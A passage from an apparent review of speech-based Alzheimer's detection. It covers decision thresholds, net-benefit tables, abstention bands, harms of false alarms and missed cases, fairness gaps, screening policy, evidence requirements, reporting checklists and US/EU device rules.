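A threshold of 50% means that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 19 times as bad, 5%. Clinicians may find it easier to say how many people they would assess to find one patient, and an answer of ten also gives a threshold of 10%. The right threshold depends on what follows a referral and on what each error does to a person, so reasonable clinicians will give a range.

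Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue against two common ways of choosing a threshold. The Youden index picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which treats the two as equally important. Choosing a threshold to meet a fixed target, such as 90% sensitivity, ignores how many false alarms result. The retuned threshold on Lu is an example.

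Decision-curve analysis compares a classifier with the simple policies of referring everyone and referring nobody. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the net benefit at a threshold t as

net benefit = sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × t / (1 − t).

The first term counts patients found, and the second subtracts false alarms, each weighted by its harm relative to a missed patient. Referring nobody always has a net benefit of 0. The table shows net benefit multiplied by 1,000, which is the number of patients found per 1,000 people assessed, after subtracting the weighted false alarms.

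| Per 1,000 people, 100 with AD | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold | 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 53 | 0 | −125 | −286 |
| Pitt test figures | 89 | 84 | 73 | 58 |
| Lu figures, original threshold | 37 | 30 | 13 | −10 |
| Lu figures, retuned threshold | 48 | 7 | −90 | −215 |

With its Pitt figures, the classifier beats both simple policies at all four thresholds. With its Lu figures, about 7% of the people it clears and 26% of those it flags have AD, so it helps only clinics whose threshold lies between those two values. A clinic with a lower threshold would want to assess even the people the classifier clears, and one with a higher threshold would not want to assess even those it flags.

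The retuned version is never the best choice. Wherever it beats referring everyone, the original threshold does better still.

The Lu estimates are imprecise. If sensitivity were 23%, the low end of its confidence interval, the net benefit at a 10% threshold would fall from 30 to 9. If specificity were also at the low end of its interval, 68%, the classifier would do more harm than good.

Recording and transcribing people also takes effort. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people a clinic would be willing to test with a perfect test to find one patient. If the answer is 50, the clinic subtracts 1/50, or 20 per 1,000, from the net benefit. With the Lu figures, that leaves 10 per 1,000 at the 10% threshold.

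The remote questionnaire-and-speech model does well by this measure. At its own threshold of 0.066, which corresponds to counting a miss as about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, its net benefit is about 52 per 1,000 people tested, compared with less than 15 for referring everyone.

A decision curve plots these values for every threshold that clinicians consider reasonable. *Development and validation of a dementia risk prediction model*, which predicts dementia over three years without using speech, covers thresholds from 0% to 20% and includes an age-only model for comparison. A speech classifier needs the same comparison because a clinic already knows each patient's age. If the classifier's curve isn't higher than the age-only curve, recording speech adds no benefit over knowing age.

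### When the classifier should give no answer

A classifier can abstain when its probability is close to the threshold. Lima and colleagues sorted people into green (probability up to 45%), amber (45% to 65%) and red (above 65%), and measured performance only on the green and red groups.

| | Sensitivity, everyone | Sensitivity, without amber | Specificity, everyone | Specificity, without amber |
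|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSSo test set | 69.4% | 67.6% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| 22 retirement-home residents | 70.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 73.5% |

The 22 residents had no dementia diagnosis. Eight had normal MMSE scores and 14 had lower ones. Eight of the residents spoke Spanish, which GPT-4o translated into English. The bands greatly improved specificity in both groups, but the classifier labeled nearly half of the impaired residents it gave an answer for as unimpaired.

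Sensitivity calculated without the amber group is hard to interpret because it leaves out patients who may still get help. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are amber. A sensitivity of 67.6% among the other 80 means that 54 are red and 26 are green. If everyone rated red or amber sees a clinician, 74 of the 100 patients do. So do the healthy people rated amber, whom the specificity of 96.7% also leaves out. A fair report gives the number of patients and controls in each band.

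Wu and colleagues also let their model decline uncertain cases. When it answered only if its confidence was at least 80%, accuracy on ADReSS rose from 80% to 92%. They don't report how many people it declined. If it declined half of the 48 speakers, 92% would mean 22 correct answers out of 24.

Abstaining doesn't always change what happens to the patient. If a clinic refers everyone who is red or amber, it has just lowered the threshold to 45%. An amber band is useful only if it leads to a different step, such as a second recording, another speaking task or a short cognitive test. The clinic can then place the band around its own threshold and widen it if the extra test is cheap and accurate.

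The edges of the band also depend on prevalence. Lima and colleagues set theirs on data in which about half the speakers had AD. In a clinic where 10% of patients have AD and nothing else differs, 45% and 65% on the classifier's scale correspond to true probabilities of about 8% and 16%. Those edges would be reasonable for a clinic with a 10% threshold, but a clinic that read the 45% literally would think it was clearing people with nearly an even chance of having AD.

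Abstaining only when confidence is low will miss some cases that need a clinician, because a model can assign high confidence to speech unlike anything in its training data. The program should therefore also abstain if the transcript is implausibly short, if the developers never tested the person's language or task, or if most of the words come from the examiner. For a prompted LLM, a three-to-two vote over five runs is another reason to abstain, although a unanimous answer can still be wrong.

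## Harms of wrong results and the evidence needed before clinical use

The relative harm of missed patients and false alarms depends on what happens to people after each error. This differs between a website for worried members of the public, a family doctor's practice and a memory clinic, so the same classifier may need a different threshold in each.

### After a false alarm

A false alarm causes worry, which may continue even after further tests prove the result wrong. Advisory Board (2020), a US health-care research firm, quotes the geriatrics professor Benjamin Bensadon, who warned that a positive result can make people doubt their memory for the rest of their lives. It also describes the largest relevant trial, which compared 1,723 older adults screened for cognitive impairment with 1,693 who weren't. Screening made no measurable difference to quality of life, and the screened group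 was no more depressed or anxious. But most screened people got a negative result, so the group averages could easily hide distress among the few with false alarms.

More tests follow. In July 2026, Belgian experts described the usual sequence in *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*. It starts with a clinical evaluation in primary care, followed by a specialist assessment, an MRI scan and a blood test for tau. A spinal fluid sample or an amyloid scan then confirms the result. Most false alarms should end at the first step, when a healthy person does well on an ordinary cognitive test.

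Skipping that step is risky because many healthy older people have amyloid in their brains. In *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* (König, Tröger and colleagues, 2026), 20 of 47 healthy volunteers in Scotland (43%) had abnormal amyloid results in their spinal fluid. The volunteers came from an AD prevention project, so the share in the general population is probably lower. Still, if a clinic sent flagged people straight to an amyloid test, the test would appear to confirm many false alarms. The Belgian experts therefore recommend biomarker tests only for people with measurable cognitive decline, and they stress that amyloid alone doesn't establish a diagnosis of AD.

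An Alzheimer's label can also cause harm. *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025) is the plan for the next review of screening by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care. It lists possible harms, including effects on insurance, driving privileges and independence, as well as depression and anxiety. A classifier's output has no legal force, but a diagnosis that follows from it can. In California, for example, doctors must report dementia to the health authorities, who inform the driver-licensing agency. Doctors and courts judge legal capacity separately for each decision, but a premature entry in a medical record could lead relatives, banks or employers to treat someone as incapable. A program should therefore recommend an assessment and leave the word "Alzheimer's" out of the record until a clinician has made the diagnosis.

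An "AD" label can do harm even when the classifier has correctly detected impairment. USPSTF's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* cites a review in which 32% of people with MCI developed dementia within five years. In other studies, between 10% and 40% returned to normal cognition over four or five years. A person with MCI who gets that label from a two-class model may never develop dementia.

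### After a miss

A missed case should weigh more when a memory clinic uses the classifier to sort referrals than when a screening program uses it. If a screening program misses someone who had no plans to see a doctor, that person is no worse off than before, unless the normal result persuades them to ignore later symptoms. Patients on a clinic's waiting list already have a reason to be there, and a miss could move them down the list or off it.

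A delayed diagnosis can leave a treatable problem untreated. Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, list the main reasons for early detection: doctors can look for reversible causes, stop harmful medicines, treat depression and arrange support for the family. Classifiers trained only on AD patients and healthy controls are a particular worry because someone whose memory problems come from a drug or depression may describe the kitchen scene well, and a "healthy" result could end the search for the cause. Later diagnosis also leaves less time to plan care and adds to the emotional, physical and financial burden on families (*Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, 2026).

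A late diagnosis can also prevent a patient from getting the newest drugs. Doctors give lecanemab and donanemab, which remove amyloid from the brain, to people with confirmed amyloid and either MCI or mild dementia. A patient whose disease moves past the mild stage before diagnosis no longer qualifies. How much this matters depends on the country. *Blood biomarkers to improve dementia diagnostic accuracy* reports that draft guidance from NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England funds, rejected both drugs for public funding.

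LLM errors may affect treatment in other ways if clinics use the models for more than a yes-or-no label. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, warn that an error could change a patient's eligibility for treatment or delay safety monitoring. For example, an invented cognitive-test score could put someone in the wrong disease stage.

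### Errors that fall unequally

Two common definitions of fairness compare error rates between groups. Equality of opportunity means the classifier has the same sensitivity in each group. Equalized odds means both its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate are the same in each group. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of patients whatever their schooling, but flags 10% of healthy people with long schooling and 30% of those with little. It satisfies equality of opportunity but not equalized odds, and healthy people with little schooling are three times as likely to face needless worry and tests.

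*The Voice of Equity* (2026) applied both definitions to speech-based detection by gender, age, education and language. It also tested several ways to reduce bias and found that the right one depends on the model and the group. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and Nöth, 2026) found systematic differences in performance by gender, age and depression on the Pitt corpus. Its models use the sound of speech, so the differences may not carry over to transcripts. But a text model trained on Pitt learns from the same people, and Sheng and colleagues found a gap between men and women with BERT.

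Human listeners can be biased too. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2025), He, Li and colleagues asked 16 Chinese listeners to judge Chinese and Greek recordings, and they identified male speech as AD more often. This was linked to shimmer, a slight unsteadiness in the loudness of the voice. Transcripts don't contain shimmer, which is one advantage of text. However, if clinicians have a similar bias and it affects their diagnoses, a text model will learn it from the labels.

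The test sets are too small to show how large these gaps are. Taherinezhad and colleagues list 21 women and 14 men with AD in the ADReSSo test set, and 23 women and 13 men among the controls. A classifier that finds 11 of the 14 men has a sensitivity of 79%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 92%. A study needs about 250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 85% and 75%, but ADReSSo has 122 patients in total.

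Dialect and ethnicity are harder still to examine with the standard corpora. Speech recognition is one known source of unequal errors. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, and found average word error rates of 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Recognisers have improved since then, so a clinic should measure the gap with its own software. If the errors resemble the broken sentences of AD, healthy speakers of the dialect that is transcribed less accurately will get more false alarms.

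Recruiting more widely helps, but measuring accuracy in each group takes many patients. Colonel and colleagues recorded 787 primary-care patients in New York, of whom 32% were Black and 26% Hispanic. About 21% of the patients had low cognitive scores. If that share was the same in each group, the study had about 53 impaired Black patients, and an estimate of sensitivity for that group would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The study also excluded people who couldn't complete the interview in English.

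### The case for cheap screening

More than half of Americans with AD or a related dementia have no diagnosis. For the milder condition MCI, *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* cites an estimate that only 8% of older Americans who have it are formally diagnosed. Fewer than a third of older adults ever take one of the existing short paper tests, according to Colonel and colleagues. Doctors who rely on the usual history and physical examination miss up to 76% of impaired patients. Recording a conversation needs only a cheap microphone and takes none of the doctor's time.

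Public demand is part of the argument for early detection. A letter to Congress published by the National Consumers League (2026) reports that nearly four in five Americans would want to know if they had AD before the symptoms became disruptive. The letter supports the ASAP Act, a bill that would let Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, cover blood tests for dementia screening. It doesn't mention speech tests, although the same argument applies to them. However, people who want to know whether they have AD would not necessarily accept a test whose positive results are usually wrong.

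Colonel and colleagues provide the most realistic evidence for speech screening, because their patients had no diagnosis and were attending routine visits. They recorded each visit with a microphone on the patient's collar, cut the recording into 30-second pieces, and converted each piece into numbers with the speech model Whisper. They then trained XGBoost to estimate the probability of impairment from the sound alone, not the words. The AUC was 0.733 in New York and 0.727 in 179 patients from Chicago, who were not in the training data.

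The ranking held up in another city, Chicago, but sensitivity fell from 83% to 68% and specificity rose from 44% to 64%. In a practice where 200 of every 1,000 older patients are impaired, the program would flag 427 people at the Chicago rates, of whom 136 are impaired and 291 are not. It would miss the other 64 impaired patients.

By the decision rule for thresholds, a tool with those figures helps only practices whose threshold for assessing someone is a probability of impairment between about 11% and 32%. Because the next step after a flag would be only a ten-minute cognitive test, some practices may have a threshold below 11%. Those practices would do better to give everyone the test.

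The study's definition of impairment also limits what a flag means. It counted patients as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation below the norm for their age and education on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the reference population would fall below that line, and in New York 21% did. Many of the "impaired" patients may have been at the lower end of the normal range.

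In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, Heitz, Engler and Langer (2026) also predicted low cognitive scores instead of a diagnosis. They reached an AUC of up to 0.81 with recordings of 1,003 older adults. Linguistic and acoustic measures predicted cognitive scores four times as well as demographic information alone. Many AD studies leave out this kind of comparison.

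### The case against it

Finding more people with impairment helps them only if it leads to something useful. USPSTF's current recommendation, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), gives screening an "I" grade, meaning the evidence is insufficient to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The grade applies to older adults without recognised symptoms and doesn't advise doctors against assessing someone who has memory complaints.

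Little of the existing speech research would count under the USPSTF's 2025 plan for updating its screening advice. The reviewers will look for trials and comparative studies of whether screening improves decisions, health, safety or the lives of caregivers at least three months later. They will exclude studies that recruited from memory clinics and case-control studies of accuracy, which recruit known patients and healthy people separately, as Pitt, ADReSS and ADReSSo did. They will consider a very brief test only if at least two studies have reported on it.

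The update may take a while. On 19 and 20 November 2026, the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) lists cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression as the recommendations discussed there, and describes a year and a half of cancelled meetings and staff losses. The outcome matters commercially because most US insurers must cover a service with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient.

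An argument against early blood testing also applies to speech tests. In *Blood-Based Biomarkers for Alzheimer Disease in Primary Care*, Hazan, Salemme and colleagues (2026) argue that the main obstacle is the lack of a diagnostic pathway in which a result has a clear use. They expect diagnostic tests to gradually become unofficial screening in general practice, where AD is rarer and patients' problems are more varied. They also point out that a negative result is useful only if it changes what the doctor does. A speech test therefore has no value when it clears someone the doctor will assess anyway.

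A small American pilot study by Vasallo, Linz and colleagues (2026) illustrates the problem of undefined next steps. The researchers put an automated speech test on BrainGuide, a website for people concerned about their memory. Of the 416 users who began the test, 154 finished. The program rated 42% of those who finished as high risk and 32% as medium risk. Of the 50 people who answered a further question, 31 said they would see a doctor.

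The pilot didn't measure how many of the high ratings were correct or whether users went to a doctor. Visitors to such a site are more likely than others to have problems, so a high share of positive results is plausible, but a test with many false alarms would also produce one. The authors work for the patient group that runs the site, for ki:elements, which makes the test, and for Eisai, which sells lecanemab.

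### The accuracy that guidelines ask of blood tests

Blood tests for AD are a useful comparison because an expert panel has set a minimum accuracy for them. The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) accepts a blood test for triage if it has at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity against spinal-fluid tests, amyloid scans or post-mortem findings. A test can replace spinal-fluid analysis or a scan only if both figures are at least 90%. The panel cautions that many commercial tests do not meet these thresholds.

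These standards apply only in specialist care, to people with measurable impairment. Under the guideline, clinicians should also not order a blood test before a comprehensive clinical evaluation, according to Practical Neurology's *Alzheimer’s Association Issues Its First Blood-Based Biomarker Guideline for Alzheimer’s Diagnosis*.

König and colleagues checked a speech score against spinal fluid, which allows a direct comparison. The score combines 70 measures from two tasks, learning a word list and naming animals, and doesn't use picture description. They chose the threshold for amyloid on the Scottish group, then applied it to a Spanish group and to primary-care patients in Sweden. Several of them work for ki:elements, which makes both this test and the one on BrainGuide.

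The Swedish group had the best results, with 74% sensitivity and 64% specificity for amyloid. The table applies each pair of figures to 1,000 hypothetical people with memory complaints. Half of them have amyloid, which is close to the share among the Swedish patients without dementia.

| Per 1,000 people, 500 with amyloid | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flagged people who have amyloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
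| Minimum for replacing a scan (90%, 90%) | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Minimum for triage (90%, 75%) | 450 | 50 | 125 | 78% |
| Speech score in Sweden (74%, 64%) | 370 | 130 | 180 | 67% |

The speech score misses more than twice as many people as the minimum sensitivity for triage allows. Its sensitivity was lower elsewhere, at 50% in Spain and 60% in Scotland. The AUC in Scotland was 0.56 (interval 0.34 to 0.74), so the score may have been no better than guessing there.

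The score may also predict amyloid only indirectly, by detecting how impaired people are. In the Swedish group, abnormal amyloid and tau were much more common among people with MCI than among those with normal test results, so a score that measured only impairment would partly separate the biomarker groups. Reliance on impairment would explain why the score did worst in Scotland, where the volunteers were healthy.

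Madden and colleagues' classifier would have met even the stricter standard on Pitt, but not on Lu. Both tests compared patients with healthy people, whereas the blood-test standard is for the harder task of identifying which impaired people have AD. A speech classifier has to pass the same kind of test before it is comparable to a blood test.

### What to demand before clinical use

A clinic or health service should ask a developer for the following evidence in this order, because each step costs more than the last and a failure at any step makes the later ones pointless.

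1. **An external test.** The developer runs the frozen system, including its threshold, on people whom another team recruited.
2. **A silent trial in the intended clinic.** The system runs on consecutive patients, but neither staff nor patients see its results, so errors can't affect care.
3. **A prospective study against a specialist diagnosis or biomarkers.** The researchers fix the plan and the sample size beforehand, and every participant gets the full assessment, whatever the classifier's answer.
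4. **A trial of the consequences.** Some practices or patients use the system and others don't, and the researchers compare diagnoses, treatment, distress and the specialists' workload.
5. **Monitoring after release.** The clinic keeps checking the system's errors, and the developer reports every change to it.

Silent trials often reveal practical problems that don't show up in a research corpus, such as relatives who answer for the patient, poor microphones or people who refuse to be recorded. In Colonel and colleagues' study, 1,737 of the 2,894 people reached by telephone declined to take part. A silent trial should count people who decline, because a clinic can't screen anyone who refuses to be recorded.

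Assessing everyone matters because examining only the people a classifier flagged leaves out the patients it missed. Suppose a classifier flags 44 of 100 patients. If specialists examine only the people it flagged, they will confirm those 44 cases and miss the other 56, so sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 44%. When assessing everyone is too expensive, researchers can examine a random sample of the people the classifier cleared and use it to estimate the total number of missed cases.

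Sample size matters here as much as it does on ADReSS. The reported figures imply that Colonel and colleagues' Chicago group included only about 34 impaired patients. With so few patients, the sensitivity of 68% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way from chance alone, yet the paper reports an interval of about 6 points. The researchers averaged the results of several models trained on different parts of the New York data, so their interval probably reflects differences between models and omits most of the uncertainty from which patients were sampled. In a practice where 20% of patients are impaired, estimating a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 points would take nearly 1,000 people.

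Few LLM studies have reached even the second step. Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of generative LLMs in AD and MCI up to April 2026, and none tested the models prospectively in clinical use. Only two counted the statements that models made up. Most concerned patient education, and the three on diagnosis used brain scans or doctors' notes, so the review covers little speech research. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer’s disease* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 25 studies of LLMs in screening, several of them on ADReSS or ADReSSo. Most were about building and testing models, and few were about using them in real clinics.

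After release, the simplest number to watch is the share of people the system flags each month. If a clinic tests 200 people a month and normally flags 25%, chance moves that share by about 6 points either way. A larger change suggests that the patients, the microphones or the software have changed. The clinic also needs to follow up a sample of the people the classifier cleared, since a loss of sensitivity may hardly change the number of flags. The developer can catch software changes before they reach patients by rerunning a fixed set of test transcripts after every update to the speech recogniser or the LLM.

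### What the reporting checklists require

Three checklists cover most of the information a reader needs to judge such studies. They list what authors must report, but a badly designed study can still meet their requirements.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Authors who follow it describe where the data came from, how they chose participants and defined the outcome, and why the sample was large enough. They explain how they handled missing data and class imbalance, report ranking and calibration with confidence intervals, and describe what they did about fairness and how others can access the data and code. A paper on ADReSS that followed the checklist would have to justify a test set of 48 people.

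TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the TRIPOD reporting checklist to large language models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and which ones apply depends on the task. Authors using it report the exact model version, the prompts, the settings, how they turned the model's text into a result, and the role of human reviewers. These details matter for picture descriptions, where changing the label words or the order of the examples can change the score by several points.

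STARD-AI, also from 2025, is a 40-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It covers the reference diagnosis, the flow of participants, how the data were handled and divided, and a table of the AI's results against the true diagnoses. If every paper included that table, readers would not have to reconstruct the four counts from percentages and could spot swapped labels much more easily. A prospective speech study should follow STARD-AI, and also TRIPOD-LLM if it uses an LLM.

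### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In both places, the intended use largely determines which rules apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for "computerized cognitive assessment aids", prescription software that interprets a person's scores on a set of cognitive tasks. By definition, these products don't identify whether a person has a clinical diagnosis. A speech program that reports a level of cognitive function might fit this category. One that reports AD from a picture description doesn't, and its maker would need separate authorisation for the diagnostic claim.

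The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation (a notified body) must review it before sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

A speech score that is too inaccurate for diagnosis can still be useful in drug trials. According to König and colleagues, several Alzheimer's trials already use their score to choose volunteers for further testing. A false alarm there leads to a fuller assessment by the trial's staff, who would have examined the volunteer before enrolment anyway.

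Hosted LLMs fit poorly into either system, because a regulator's decision applies to the product the maker tested. The FDA can approve a plan for certain future changes to an AI device in advance, but such a plan would not cover an LLM provider replacing its model without notice. A developer can avoid the problem by running a fixed version of an open model on its own computers, which also keeps patients' speech in-house.
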